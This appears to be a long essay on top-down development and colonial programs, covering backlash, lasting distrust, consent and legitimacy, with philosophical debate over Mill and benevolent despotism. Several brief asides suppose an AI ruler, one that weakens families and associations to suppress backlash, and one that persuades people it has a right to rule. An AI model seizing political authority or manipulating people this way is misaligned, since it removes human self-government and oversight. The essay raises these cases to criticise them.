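The Millennium Villages Project, led by the economist Jeffrey Sachs, tested whether outside help could lift whole villages out of poverty. For ten years from 2005, it supported farming, health, schooling and water all at once at ten main sites in ten African countries. It aimed to meet the Millennium Development Goals, the United Nations' targets for 2015. Eran Bendavid, a physician at Stanford, put the cost at about $120 per person per year.

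In 2012 the project's researchers reported in *The Lancet* that child mortality in the villages had fallen three times as fast as in the countries around them. Critics pointed out that the national figures covered an earlier and longer period, and that child deaths in those countries had recently begun to fall much faster. The project withdrew the claim. The economists Michael Clemens and Gabriel Demombynes had already warned about this kind of comparison. Many more people in the Kenyan villages had mobile phones than when the project began, for example, but the same was true across Kenya.

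The organizers had not chosen the villages at random or picked comparison villages at the start. Bendavid called this a "wasted opportunity" in Stanford FSI's *The fog of development*. The project did not bring in the statistician Shira Mitchell to design a full evaluation until 2014, nine years after it began, so she had to choose the comparison villages after the fact.

Mitchell, Gelman and colleagues (*The Millennium Villages Project*, 2018) found that the project villages did significantly better on 30 of 40 outcomes, with the largest effects in farming and health. The sites met a third of the development targets. Sachs co-wrote the evaluation, although an independent African research centre oversaw the work. *Reconciling evaluations of the Millennium Villages Project* (Gelman, Mitchell and colleagues, 2020) discusses a more pessimistic evaluation of a later site in northern Ghana by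 an outside group, Itad.

The project probably improved health and harvests, but the estimates are too high if it chose villages that were already more promising in ways the data don't show. The evaluation also compares the whole package with no project, so it doesn't show whether doing everything at once worked better than, say, spending the same money on clinics alone. Sachs had argued that the combination was what mattered, but the project wasn't set up to test that idea, so nobody had to hide evidence against it.

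### Do elections and a free press prevent famine?

Villagers who get a useless project from a foreign donor can't vote the donor out, as voters can with a government that ignores them. The economist Amartya Sen thought this kind of pressure from voters was decisive in preventing famines. He argued that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press. Newspapers and opposition parties report hunger early, and a government that lets people starve is likely to lose the next election. If Sen is right, democracy deals with all three faults, because it makes bad news harder to stop or falsify and gives politicians a reason to act on it.

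The contrast between India and China fits his claim. The 1943 Bengal famine, under British rule, killed at least two million people. India has had nothing on that scale since independence, while China had the worst famine in history. The wider record fits too. Meng and colleagues note that more than 60% of the twentieth century's famine deaths happened in economies without markets, such as China, the Soviet Union and North Korea. But these countries lacked private trade in food as well as free elections, so the totals don't show which mattered more. Democracies also tend to be richer, which could explain some of the difference.

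China's later history shows that a country can avoid famine without democracy. The government cut its share of the grain harvest from almost 30% in 1960 to about 10% by 1965, and began to import grain. Output per head later fell by 5 to 10% several times, and no famine followed. This is consistent with Sen's claim that democracy is enough to prevent famine, since he didn't claim that it was necessary.

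Possible counterexamples to Sen's claim include Bihar in India in 1966–67, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, all of which had elected governments. Sen's defenders can reply that few people died by the standards of great famines, or that these democracies weren't working well. That may be true, but if every famine counts as evidence that a democracy wasn't working, no famine could disprove the claim. It is safer to conclude that elections and a free press make mass starvation much less likely.

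They seem to do less about harm that is slow and widespread. Sen and the economist Jean Drèze calculated that India's ordinary death rate was so much higher than China's that the difference amounted to more deaths every eight years or so than the Chinese famine had caused. Undernourished children die in every district every week, and this is rarely front-page news. Press attention can also give officials a reason to hide a problem, as it did for Westmoreland in 1967.

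## Backlash and lasting distrust

Voters and newspapers can make a government correct its mistakes. People without a vote or a press respond to unwanted programs in other ways, which sometimes leave the organizers further from their goal than if the program had never begun.

Backlash is a reaction that moves people further from a program's aim than they would have been without it. Suppose a government wants families in a border region to speak the national language at home. Today 40% do, and in ten years 50% would without any intervention. The government bans the local language from schools. If the share is 45% ten years later, there has been a backlash, even though the share rose. If it is 55%, the ban worked, even if many people protested against it.

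Most resistance takes forms other than backlash, such as evasion and open revolt. People evade a program by fleeing, smuggling or working slowly, and this needn't change what anybody wants. Tanzanian villagers did it when they neglected the communal fields for their own plots. Flight is also a common response to hostile neighbours. Ferrara and Fishback (2020), in *Discrimination, Migration, and Economic Outcomes*, found that Germans in the United States left counties that had lost many men in the First World War, where anti-German feeling had grown. People who revolt openly are trying to stop a program or bring down those running it. Lasting distrust is a belief that an authority is dangerous. It can outlive the program by decades and attach to people who had no part in it, such as a nurse who arrives with a vaccine fifty years later.

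### How a program can backfire

One proposed explanation for backlash is that people who think a government is attacking their group may identify with that group more strongly. In a model by the economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton, a school that promotes a single ideal of the good pupil alienates children whose backgrounds differ too much from that ideal.

Parents can also compensate at home for what a school suppresses. Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier, who built the standard economic models of this, assume that parents want their children to share their culture and work harder to pass it on when other influences pull the children away. By itself, this only weakens a policy's effect. If a ban removes ten hours a week of German at school and the parents add six at home, the child still gets less German than before. For a backlash, the response has to exceed what was lost. That might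 happen if many parents react at once, because they fill the Sunday schools and clubs, and each child then has more friends who care about being German.

The third mechanism is that people learn the authority is dangerous, which can happen in any culture. People who have watched soldiers force injections on their neighbours, blinding some of them, have good reason to avoid injections, even though the next doctor's may be safe.

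### The ban on German in Ohio and Indiana

In 1919 Ohio and Indiana banned German from all their elementary schools, including private and church ones. Neighbouring Michigan and Kentucky did not, although Michigan's campaign against German had been about as intense as Ohio's. Americans had long praised German immigrants as quick to assimilate, so a policy meant to make their children more American seemed likely to succeed.

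In *Backlash*, Fouka (2020) used these laws to test whether it did. The study compared American-born sons of German parents on both sides of the state borders, and compared those young enough to have been in school under the ban with those too old. In a 2016 draft, Fouka describes following 14,593 of these boys and men from the 1920 census into later ones, using their names, birthplaces and ages.

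According to the draft, men exposed to the ban gave their own children more German names, a shift about as large as the one from Ted to Adelbert. They were 7 to 9 percentage points more likely to marry another German-American, and about 7 points less likely to volunteer for the US Army in the Second World War (the average rate among the younger men was 13%). The ban did not reduce their years of schooling, so poorer education does not seem to explain these differences.

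Outcomes for older men in the two groups of states had not been diverging beforehand, and Italian-Americans in Ohio and Indiana did not volunteer less. But the comparison covers only four states, so another event in two of them could distort the results. The marriage result is the least certain, because the estimate had the opposite sign before Fouka adjusted for how many German partners were available.

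Some details suggest that parents drove the backlash. Among men with a German father and a non-German mother, the ban did not lead to more German names, though these men also volunteered less. The effect on names was larger in counties with more Lutherans, whose churches were especially committed to teaching in German. It was also larger where Germans were a smaller share of the population, perhaps because parents there could not count on their children's friends to maintain the culture. This last result is weak evidence, because a larger community could just as plausibly have organized a stronger reaction.

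German immigrants sometimes responded to pressure by conforming instead. Fouka (2019), in *How Do Immigrants Respond to Discrimination?*, found that during the First World War they gave themselves and their children more American-sounding names and filed more petitions for citizenship, especially in states that were more hostile to Germans. An adult who needs a job has an immediate reason to look American. The men in the school study named their children years later, when hostility had faded and a German name carried less risk. So pressure may have produced outward conformity first and a backlash in the next generation.

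Not every language law backfired, either. According to a summary by SIOE, a society for the study of institutions, another study found that English-only laws made very little difference to immigrant children in general, who were learning English quickly anyway. The backlash seems to have come from a group that had built its own schools and saw the state intervene in them.

### Islamic schools in Indonesia

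Between 1973 and 1980, Indonesia's president, Suharto, spent oil revenue on as many as 61,000 new primary schools. The government wanted to get more children into school and raise them as Indonesians first, with a common language and the official state ideology, Pancasila. Many Muslim leaders saw the new schools as an attack on their own schools. Some preachers told families to keep their children away and said the schools' official initials, SDN, stood for the Indonesian for "school in hell".

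*Religion, Education, and the State* (Bazzi, Hilmy and Marx, 2025) traced what happened next, using registers with the founding dates of almost 380,000 schools. For six years after a state school opened in a village, new Islamic primary schools opened there at about twice the usual rate. Islamic junior secondary schools followed as the first pupils finished primary school. Villagers paid for many of these schools with donated harvest money and religious endowments of land, at a time when the price of rice had just risen by 280% in a year. The response was stronger in places with good rice land or large endowments.

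Bazzi and colleagues found that each new state school the program built per 1,000 children made a child 7% less likely to end their education in an Islamic primary school. But it made the child about 5% more likely to end it in an Islamic school of any level, because Islamic secondary schools took in many graduates of the state's primary schools.

The effects on politics and religion were also the opposite of what Suharto wanted. For each extra school per 1,000 children, his party's share of the vote fell by 2.5 percentage points between the 1971 and 1977 elections. Among people young enough to have attended the new schools, each extra school was also associated with a 19% higher score on an index of religious practices such as prayer and fasting, and more of them could read Arabic. They were no more attached to Pancasila than older people, and the Muslims among them were less likely to speak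 Indonesian at home. But their support for Islamic law did not measurably increase.

Not all of this was resentment. Oil prices collapsed in the early 1980s, before the government could build the secondary schools it had planned, so pupils who wanted to continue might have found places only in Islamic schools. With more state secondary schools, they might have turned out less devout. The fall in the vote is better evidence of a reaction, because it came before any of the new pupils could vote. However, Suharto's elections were not fully free, and only one of them took place before the program began.

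Another clue comes from a 1982 school uniform rule that effectively banned the veil in state schools. Among children born from 1973 on, who were young enough for the rule to affect them, the increase in Islamic schooling due to the program was about two thirds larger for girls than for boys.

### Injections at gunpoint

Between 1921 and 1956, French military doctors ran campaigns in Cameroon and French Equatorial Africa against sleeping sickness, a deadly disease spread by tsetse flies. Their teams forced whole villages, often at gunpoint, to undergo blood tests and spinal taps. In 1928 they examined 663,971 people in Cameroon alone. They treated people, including some not known to be ill, with atoxyl, an arsenic-based drug that partly or completely blinded up to 20% of patients. Later they injected everyone with Lomidine as a preventive, though doctors considered it too dangerous for Europeans.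 It turned out that the drug did not prevent the disease.

Lowes and Montero (2021), in *The Legacy of Colonial Medicine in Central Africa*, digitized thirty years of military records of where the teams had gone and compared them with health surveys from the 1990s onwards. Young children had received about half of the recommended vaccines on average, but fifteen years of visits, compared with none, was associated with a share 5.8 percentage points lower. It was also associated with a 5.4-point higher rate of refusing a free finger-prick blood test for anaemia or HIV.

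The doctors might have gone more often to places that were already suspicious of outsiders. To address this, Lowes and Montero compared places by how much better their soil suited cassava than millet, the older crop. Preparing cassava means soaking it in water, where tsetse flies bite, so the teams made more visits where the soil favored cassava. Estimates based only on this soil difference were larger, at 12.5 points for vaccines and 8.2 for refusals. In the part of Cameroon that Britain had ruled, where the French teams never went, the same difference predicted neither outcome.

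The size of the effect on refusals is doubtful. Only 4.8% of people in the surveys refused the test, so an effect of 5.4 points for an average amount of exposure would mean that almost nobody refuses in places the teams never visited. People can also refuse because they fear the result. But the distrust is specific to medicine. People in heavily visited areas trusted their neighbours, the police and local government as much as people elsewhere did, and World Bank projects there did worse in health but not in other fields. An AI system that gave good medical advice could meet the same suspicion because of what an earlier system had done.

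### Sterilization in India and a false vaccination drive in Pakistan

Distrust can also build quickly. In June 1975 Indira Gandhi's government in India declared a state of emergency that lasted 21 months. It censored the press and jailed about 140,000 people without trial. It also set sterilization targets for the states and pressured public servants to meet them. Those given quotas, who in some states included teachers and tax collectors, could lose their pay or their jobs if they fell short. In 1976–77 officials had more than eight million people sterilized, many against their will.

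*When Sterilizations Lower Immunizations* (Pelras and Renk, 2022) counts a state's sterilizations as excessive if they exceeded the level the central government had considered achievable. It compares children born after the campaign with their older siblings and with older children in the same village. Where half the sterilizations were excessive, the younger children were 17% less likely to have had any vaccine, and 34% less likely to have had the triple vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, than if none had been excessive. The published version (2023) uses district-level figures and also finds a substantial fall in vaccination.

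Pelras and Renk found more evidence that vaccination fell because people lost trust than because clinics busy with sterilization had less time to vaccinate. People in the states with the most coercion were also more likely to vote against the ruling party afterwards. Those votes are more direct evidence of anger at the government than of fear of vaccines, though villagers who met the state mainly through its health workers may not have separated the two.

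The CIA lost people's trust in Pakistan without coercing anyone. In 2011 it ran a sham vaccination campaign in Abbottabad, hoping to get DNA from children in the compound where it suspected Osama bin Laden was hiding. *The Guardian* revealed the operation that July. The Pakistani Taliban, who had campaigned against vaccines for years, now had a real case to cite when they claimed that health workers were spies.

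*In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) compared children born before and after the news, in districts with more and less support for Islamist parties. Vaccination rates fell by 23 to 39% in districts with high support relative to those with low support. The economists' summary for the Cato Institute reports that the number of vaccination drives changed no differently in these districts, so a vaccine shortage is an unlikely cause. The fall was larger for girls, who the Taliban said would be sterilized by the vaccines. The study can't separate the effect of the news from the effect of the propaganda built on it, and Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann think both were needed to cause the fall.

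### Turkey after Atatürk

Turkey is the hardest of these cases to judge. Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, who founded the republic in 1923, wanted a secular nation modeled on Europe. His government abolished the caliphate, closed religious schools and courts, and replaced the Arabic script with the Latin one. The Century Foundation points out that the Ottoman Empire had been importing European laws and institutions since 1839. But Atatürk moved much faster, and neither of the two opposition parties that formed under him lasted long.

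After Atatürk died in 1938, generals and judges guarded Turkey's secular state. The army brought down elected governments in 1960, 1971 and 1980, though not always over religion, and in 1997 it helped force out a prime minister from an Islamist party. An AI ruler could likewise leave politicians alone until they threatened its founding principles.

The AKP, a party with Islamist roots, took power in 2002 and kept winning elections for more than two decades. Yildirim (2024) regards its success as a populist response to a brutal and militant secularization. Gülalp (2022), however, argues in *Secularism as a Project of Free and Equal Citizenship* that scholars have wrongly presented Turkish secularism as radical. Brockett, in *Islamic "Reaction" to the Turkish Revolution, 1923-1938*, criticizes historians of earlier unrest for treating every protest that invoked Islam as another battle between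 Islamists and secularists.

We can't tell whether the AKP's rise was a backlash, because we can't know how Turks would have voted if Atatürk had left religion alone. Other things also helped the party. It first won just after a severe banking crisis, and the state itself had expanded religious secondary schools in the 1970s. Islamist youth groups, and later Islamist votes, grew in the places where it expanded them. The early reforms had barely reached the villages, where more than 80% of the population lived, so many of the AKP's voters may have come from families that Kemalism had never changed much.

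Religious politics revived, but religious practice did not. Çokgezen's *Can the State Make you More Religious?* found that belief in God, mosque attendance and trust in the clergy fell between 2002 and 2018, while the government was promoting Islam. Ertit's *God Is Dying in Turkey as Well* (2018) also reports that people prayed less. Some of this decline may be a backlash against the AKP, but it could also be the gradual secularization that happens in many countries as they grow richer.

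Compulsory secular schooling in Turkey seems to have worked as its designers hoped, at least on women. Turkey raised it from five years to eight in 1997. *Does Secular Education Impact Religiosity, Electoral Participation and the Propensity to Vote* (Cesur and Mocan, 2013) uses this change to estimate that three more years of school made women about 40 percentage points less likely to cover their heads and about 50 points less likely to vote for an Islamic party. It finds no clear effect on men's religiosity or votes. The effects on women are so large that the exact figures are somewhat doubtful, but they are evidence against a backlash.

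The Kemalists built lasting institutions and probably made Turkey's population less religious than it would otherwise have been. They also gave religious voters a grievance that a party could organize around. A political backlash is plausible, but there is little evidence that the reforms made people more religious.

### When coercion does not backfire

In the nineteenth century, French schools taught the children of Breton- and Occitan-speaking peasants to speak French and to think of themselves as French. Many people resisted, but the policy worked. Fouka (2023), in *Language policies in education and the possibility of identity backlash*, compares this success with the failures and concludes that nation-building through schools works better when the goal is attainable, the returns are high and enforcement is strict.

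The first two conditions help explain several of these cases. A Breton child who learned French could get work far from home, much as the first pupils in Benin did. The sons of Germans in Ohio mostly knew English already, so the ban gave their families little in return for what it took away.

Strict enforcement is a less convincing condition. The French doctors in Central Africa strictly enforced their injections, and people complied for as long as the soldiers were in the village. Force can be enough when a program needs people to do something once, but vaccination has to start again with every new child, and parents who obeyed only out of fear can stop once they are no longer afraid.

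Backlash also depends on whether people have the means to respond. Indonesian Muslims had land, rice money and their own teachers. Indigenous parents in Canada had lost their children to residential schools for most of the year, so they could do little at home to make up for what the schools suppressed. That may be why those schools made pupils less likely to speak an Indigenous language as adults, whereas the ban on German seems to have made families more German. The Canadian program avoided a backlash on that measure partly by being more brutal. An AI system designed only to minimize backlash could likewise weaken the families and associations that might resist it.

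### Why silence does not show consent

Even Tanzania's villagization, which uprooted millions, met no widespread backlash. Officials can mistake such quiet for approval when people are silent because protest is dangerous, evasion is easier, or they think they are alone. Suppose 80 of the 100 adults in a village hate a program, but each will protest only after 20 others have. No one will protest, so an official who counts protests will get the same result as if everyone were happy. An AI system that recorded every complaint would do no better.

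Rulers themselves have misread this kind of quiet. In 1930 Atatürk encouraged the founding of a loyal opposition party. According to Traces of Evil's *IBDP History Exam Questions on Atatürk*, a study guide, the party drew unexpected popular support and lasted only months. In January 1977 Indira Gandhi called an election, after a year and a half in which her opponents had risked prison. Her party lost in March, which surprised most people.

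People's silence is good evidence of what they think only when they can easily refuse. The villagers whom French doctors examined at gunpoint could hardly object. Some of their grandchildren showed what they thought by refusing when a surveyor asked for a drop of blood and left them free to decline.

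## Legitimacy: consent, participation and the right to improve others

Perceived legitimacy is the belief of the governed that an authority has the right to rule them, while justified authority is the actual right to rule, whether or not the governed believe in it. A villager who refuses a blood test shows that she doesn't accept an authority, but her refusal doesn't establish whether it has a right to rule her.

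Perceived legitimacy and justified authority can exist without each other. Farmers may trust a water officer who is secretly selling their water, and half a village may take a nurse for a spy when she is enforcing a fair quarantine that an elected council passed. Surveys can measure perceived legitimacy, and a government that has plenty of it needs less force. But no survey can establish that authority is justified, because that depends on when one person may rule another. A persuasive AI system could convince people that it had a right to rule when it had none.

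### Mill's argument for despotism

John Stuart Mill worked for the East India Company for 35 years while it ruled much of India. In *On Liberty* (1859) he defended people's freedom to run their own lives, but not for children or for societies he thought were still in their childhood. He wrote that "despotism is a legitimate mode of government in dealing with barbarians" if the despot aims to improve them and succeeds (quoted in Walford, *On Liberty, Despotism and Suppression*). Mill applied this to India in *Of the Government of Dependencies by a Free State*, an 1861 book chapter. He considered foreign rule as legitimate as any other government if it did the most to move such a people to a "higher stage of improvement".

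The argument needs four premises:

1. The rulers know better than their subjects what would improve the subjects' lives.
2. They want to bring that improvement about.
3. They will succeed, and do better than any other available government.
4. They will leave once the people can govern themselves.

Mill himself seriously doubted the rulers' knowledge. He wrote that foreigners must learn slowly what an ordinary local person knows almost by instinct. They depend on local informants, can't tell whom to trust, and tend to trust the most servile. Many people in England wanted government schools in India to offer voluntary Bible lessons, and Mill accepted that they meant to be fair. But he thought no promise would convince Hindu parents that the lessons were really voluntary. Though he never visited India, he was still sure that Indians were far from ready to govern themselves.

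Mill also thought good intentions were not enough. British settlers had friends at home who would take their side, and rich Indian landholders could find advocates in Parliament, but the "silent myriads" had nobody. He concluded that making rulers answer to the governed is the best security for good government, and that making them answer to somebody else can easily do harm. His solution was a permanent body of trained administrators that had only the interests of the governed to consider. Mill, who was a senior official of the East India Company, thought it had become such a body by the end, though merchants had founded it for profit. Even an AI system without interests of its own, which might look like the administrator Mill wanted, would probably answer to the company or government that built it.

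Nobody can check in advance whether the rulers will succeed. By the time the results are known, people have lived under the despotism, perhaps for decades. Mill also mostly compared good foreign rule with rule by local despots. A stricter test would compare good foreign rule with sending teachers, doctors and engineers without conquest.

Mill thought Britain ought to let Canada and Australia go if they deliberately chose independence. He set no date for India's independence and no test of readiness for it, and Britain ruled India for almost ninety years after taking over from the East India Company in 1858. On Mill's view, the rulers judge when their subjects are ready, although deciding that they are means giving up power.

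Elsewhere in *Considerations on Representative Government*, Mill rejected the popular idea that a good despot would be the best ruler. He argued that even if the despot had superhuman ability and ran everything well, his subjects would have no reason to think about public affairs, and would gradually lose both the ability to manage them and any concern for their country. He thought a good despotism could do more harm than a bad one, because people used to mild rule lose the spirit to resist the next tyrant. A despot could permit a free press and local councils, but he would eventually face a majority that disagreed with him, and would have to either suppress it or give way and stop being a despot.

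Mill limited this last comparison to countries "at all advanced in civilisation", but it's hard to see why Indians would not become passive too. His best answer is that any real education makes people want to run their own affairs. That did happen in India, where lawyers trained in Britain, such as Gandhi and Nehru, led the movement for independence. But the rulers then leave because their subjects make them, so the argument can't rely on the rulers' willingness to go.

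### Does knowing best give anyone a right to rule?

If an AI system met all four of Mill's conditions, perhaps the strongest case that it had some authority would come from the philosopher Joseph Raz. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that the normal way to justify an authority is to show that people will act better on the reasons they already have if they follow its directives than if they decide for themselves. For example, if a farmer wants to keep her seed dry and the flood office predicts floods better than she does, she will do better to let its order to move the seed replace her own guess.

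This gives the office much less power than Mill gave his despot. Its orders have to rest on the farmer's own reasons, so it can't order her to grow tobacco because the treasury needs money. It may also have authority over her but not over a hydrologist who understands the river better. Raz also made an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, which plausibly include whom to marry.

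On Raz's account, authority depends on whether people would really do better by obeying. By this test, Tanzanian officials had no authority to make villagers grow tobacco that didn't pay, and French doctors in Central Africa had no authority to inject everybody with a drug they wrongly believed prevented sleeping sickness. The doctors' case shows a practical problem with the account. Rulers who are sincerely mistaken will claim authority they don't have, and they may be the last to discover their mistake.

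The philosopher David Estlund denies that superior knowledge is enough to give someone the right to rule. He called that inference the "expert/boss fallacy" in a 2006 Cato Unbound debate with the economist Bryan Caplan about whether people who know more economics should have more political power. Someone may be right about what the law should be, he wrote, "but what makes you boss?" In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund grants that some people know much better than others what a government should do, but denies that this settles who should govern.

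In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund accepts that there can be legitimate bosses. But people who claim power because of their expertise need a justification that all reasonable citizens could accept, and reasonable citizens can doubt that economists or college graduates know best.

In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), Caplan answered that "because I know best" is a better reason for being in charge than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's standard came close to assuming that democracy is right. The philosopher Jason Brennan argues instead that incompetent voters have no right to impose their decisions on others, so he can argue for excluding them without claiming that experts are entitled to rule. Caplan praised this approach in a blog post, *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*.

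Estlund is right that knowledge alone doesn't give anyone authority over others. A neighbour who knows more about nutrition has no right to lock your fridge. Estlund's own standard is harder to apply, because it depends on who counts as reasonable. A very capable AI system might also meet it in some areas. If its record on floods were so good that no reasonable person doubted it, the system might be entitled to decide when to evacuate a valley. People could still reasonably doubt its goals, or those of its owners, on questions where nobody can check the results against a measurement such as a river's level. Brennan's argument could justify taking power away from bad decision-makers, but someone still has to decide who gets it instead.

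### What is wrong with colonial rule that helps people?

In *What's Wrong with Colonialism* (2013), Lea Ypi argues that colonialism would be wrong even without the killing, theft and racism, because the colonizers create a political association with the colonized that denies them equal and reciprocal terms. Those terms can be denied in how the rules are made or in what they contain, so even good rules leave part of the wrong in place if one side imposed them.

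Ypi compares this to a forced marriage. Parents force their child to marry a drunk who rules the household harshly. Later they regret it and force the child to marry someone richer and kinder, but the child has still had no say. Ypi claims only that the wrong remains, and leaves open whether so great an improvement could outweigh it.

A signature doesn't always show that people have agreed to fair terms. Under the English text of the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi, Maori chiefs gave up sovereignty over New Zealand, while under the Maori text they gave up the government of their land but kept the full exercise of their chieftainship, which is close to sovereignty. People negotiating with a much more capable AI system could have similar trouble knowing what they had agreed to.

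Valentini's reply, *On the Distinctive Procedural Wrong of Colonialism* (2015), begins with an imaginary case in which Sweden peacefully takes over Canada. The Canadians keep their civil liberties and social services, and have the same right to take part in decisions as everyone else in the new union. Most people feel that Sweden has done something wrong, but Valentini thinks it is surprisingly hard to say what.

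One possible explanation of the wrong is that individual Canadians did not consent, but most Spaniards never consented to the government of Spain either, and a police officer may stop an attacker without the attacker's permission. Another is that Canada, as a group with a will of its own, did not consent. On that view, a country that took over a tyranny would wrong it even if its subjects welcomed the takeover. Valentini rejects this explanation because she thinks groups matter only for what they do for individuals.

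That leaves two explanations. Perhaps the takeover is harmless, and people object only because real takeovers are almost always violent. Or perhaps the citizens of a reasonably just country have an interest in living under institutions they see as their own creation, and Sweden has damaged that interest. Valentini concludes that, on either view, colonialism was abhorrent for many reasons but involved no distinctive procedural wrong.

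Valentini makes a convincing case that governments don't need every person's consent. The claim that a takeover wrongs nobody if it makes an unjust society just gives only limited support to benevolent rule, because Valentini's idea of justice covers how a government makes decisions as well as what people get from them, and colonial governments denied their subjects equal standing. An AI ruler couldn't fix this by giving every human the same political rights, because people who all have no political power are also equal. Valentini quotes the philosopher Ronald Dworkin making this point about private citizens in totalitarian dictatorships.

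*The Fundamental Wrong of Colonialism* (Agrawal and Buchanan 2025) locates that wrong in the colonizers' belief that the colonized could not manage their own affairs, which reduced adults to the status of children. A reply, *What Is (Fundamentally or Per Se) Wrong with Colonialism* (2026), objects that Ypi asked what makes colonialism wrong in itself, not which of its wrongs is the most fundamental.

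Mill's comparison of whole societies to children is a clear example of the belief Agrawal and Buchanan have in mind. An AI system far more capable than any human could see all of us as children too, and with better evidence than Mill had. But we let adults run their own lives because they are competent enough to do so, and they would still be competent enough if a more capable AI existed.

### Letting villagers vote

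Experiments can show how a vote affects perceived legitimacy, though not whether it gives anyone the right to rule. For *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (2010), the economist Benjamin Olken worked with a program that paid for small projects, such as roads and wells, in Indonesian villages. He randomly assigned 49 villages to choose their projects either at meetings of representatives, the usual method, or by direct vote.

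Villagers who could vote directly were far more satisfied with the program. They knew more about the project, expected to benefit more from it and said they were more willing to contribute. But villages chose much the same kinds of project with or without a direct vote. The main difference was that direct votes appeared to move the projects women had proposed to poorer parts of the village.

The result fits the Indonesian neighbours' ranking of the poor, which drew fewer complaints than a slightly more accurate formula. People may value having a say for its own sake, in which case the vote gave them a real benefit. The vote may also have shown them that their neighbours wanted the same project, so they stopped suspecting the village head of choosing it for himself. More worryingly, the result may mean that a government could win a lot of goodwill with votes that change very little.

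Taking part in one decision doesn't necessarily change who holds power in a village. Casey, Glennerster and Miguel (*Reshaping Institutions*, 2012) tested this in Sierra Leone. The program they studied gave villages grants for local projects. It also sent facilitators to help set up village committees and involve women and young people in decisions that chiefs and older men had usually made. A lottery divided 236 villages equally between the program and a comparison group.

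Afterwards, the economists gave each village real decisions to make and watched how it made them. For example, they offered a choice between two small gifts, and gave each village a tarpaulin to see who decided how to use it. The program villages had better public facilities and more trade, but they were no better at acting together, and women and young people had no more influence. Casey and colleagues had registered in advance which outcomes they would test. They showed that they could have made the program look like either a success or a failure for local institutions by choosing which results to report afterwards.

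For *Skill versus Voice in Local Development* (2018), the same economists and Maarten Voors ran a competition for project grants among these villages. In some villages, they used a test to find residents with managerial skill and encouraged the chief to let them prepare the village's proposal. This produced better proposals than leaving the choice to the chief, and it also worked better than the earlier investment in participation.

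So relying on skilled people can work better than broad participation when a task calls for skill. But the managers lived in the villages, and they were competing for a grant whose purpose was already clear. Their success is little evidence about who should decide whether a village needs a well or a market hall. It also doesn't conflict with the Indonesian result, since a vote can make people happier with a project without improving it.

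### Tanzania's schools and the approval they produced

Tanzania's villagization did poorly against its economic goals, but it seems to have changed how people saw the state. In *State Building in a Diverse Society*, Carlitz, Morjaria and colleagues (2025) studied the resettlement together with a school reform. The government nationalized the schools, made Swahili the language of instruction and introduced Political Education from the fourth year of primary school. Teachers used ruling-party documents in class, and the textbooks put the nation above the tribe.

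Carlitz and colleagues compared people by birth year and by the share of their district's rural population that lived in registered villages by 1978. Those born from 1960 to 1971 were young enough to have these lessons while the villagization policy was in force, and those born from 1948 to 1959 were too old. If the lessons worked better in the new villages, the gap between younger and older people should be larger in the more villagized districts. The main sample was 849 people from 52 districts who answered surveys in 2005 and 2008.

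| Attitude or action | Effect of one standard deviation more villagization on the younger group |
|---|---|
| Identifies with Tanzania more than with own ethnic group | +0.23 standard deviations |
| Thinks government should care for people like a parent | +0.23 |
| Trusts government TV and radio more than independent ones | +0.21 |
| Thinks citizens should respect authority more, not question leaders more | +0.17 |
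| Approves of one-party rule | +0.10 |
| Joined others to raise an issue in the past year | −5 percentage points |
| Trusts other ethnic groups | −0.14 standard deviations |

The estimates for one-party rule, raising an issue and trust in other groups are imprecise, and each could be due to chance. The effect on national identity is more certain but modest, at about a fifth of a step on a five-step scale from feeling only part of one's ethnic group to feeling only Tanzanian. A standard deviation of villagization was only 8 percentage points, so a larger difference between districts might have had a larger effect. But even the least villagized district had 52% of its rural people in registered villages, so nobody can observe what would have happened without the policy.

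The school lessons seem to have mattered more than the move to villages. People who had not finished primary school showed no clear effect, and neither did those who started school well after the policy ended. Outside the age group that had the lessons, people in heavily villagized districts identified with the nation no more than people elsewhere. Prosperity can't explain the change, because the affected group was, if anything, poorer. Carlitz and colleagues calculate that migration between districts could account for at most 36% of the effect on identity.

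An earlier thesis by Philip Osafo-Kwaako, one of the same economists, found stronger ethnic identity and less support for one-party rule. It compared different age groups and left out the people who had the lessons in the new villages, so the two studies could both be right.

Forcing people into villages did not have this effect everywhere. Carlitz and colleagues contrast Tanzania with Mozambique, which moved about 2 million people, and Ethiopia, which moved about 12 million. Both countries suffered long conflicts, and Ethiopia's ruling party lost power in 1991, though Mozambique's survived. Carlitz and colleagues think Tanzania avoided a backlash because it combined the moves with schooling. Schooling may be part of the reason, but Mozambique and Ethiopia were fighting civil wars while they moved people and Tanzania was not, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of schooling.

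The Tanzanian findings make it harder to defend a program by pointing to how people feel about it later. If the government had held a referendum on villagization in 2005, people who had sat through the lessons would probably have been more favourable than people a few years older. A supporter could have cited their votes as consent, even though the program itself had taught them to respect the state and question it less. As with the pupils of mission schools, their approval may be sincere, and a shared national identity may have helped keep Tanzania peaceful, but their approval can't show that the government had the right to move their parents.

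## Programs from above that worked

Most general accounts of planned improvement focus on disasters, but they can't establish that programs from above usually fail, because authors are more likely to write about disasters than about other programs. Suppose governments had run 1,000 large programs, 100 of which ended in disaster, and historians had written books about 30 of the disasters and five of the other programs. Disasters would make up 86% of the programs in the books but only 10% of all the programs.

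Successes are also easy to forget, since people who turn on a tap seldom think about the officials who planned the pipes. But governments and aid agencies advertise what went well. To estimate the failure rate fairly, researchers would need a list of programs compiled by someone who didn't know how they turned out.

### What the World Bank's ratings can show

The nearest thing to such a list covers aid projects. World Bank staff evaluate every completed project, and the bank's Independent Evaluation Group reviews each evaluation, according to the group's *IEG Annual Report 2025* (2025). The group publishes its ratings, mostly on a six-point scale, in a dataset called *World Bank Project Ratings*. In most years it has rated well over half of the projects at least moderately satisfactory.

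That is hard to reconcile with the idea that outside improvers nearly always fail, but it doesn't show that most projects helped people. According to the concept note for *Results and Performance of the World Bank Group 2025*, the unit rates these projects against their own objectives, so a villagization project that aimed only to get people into registered villages would have scored well. The ratings also start from the staff's own account and don't require a comparison with similar places that had no project.

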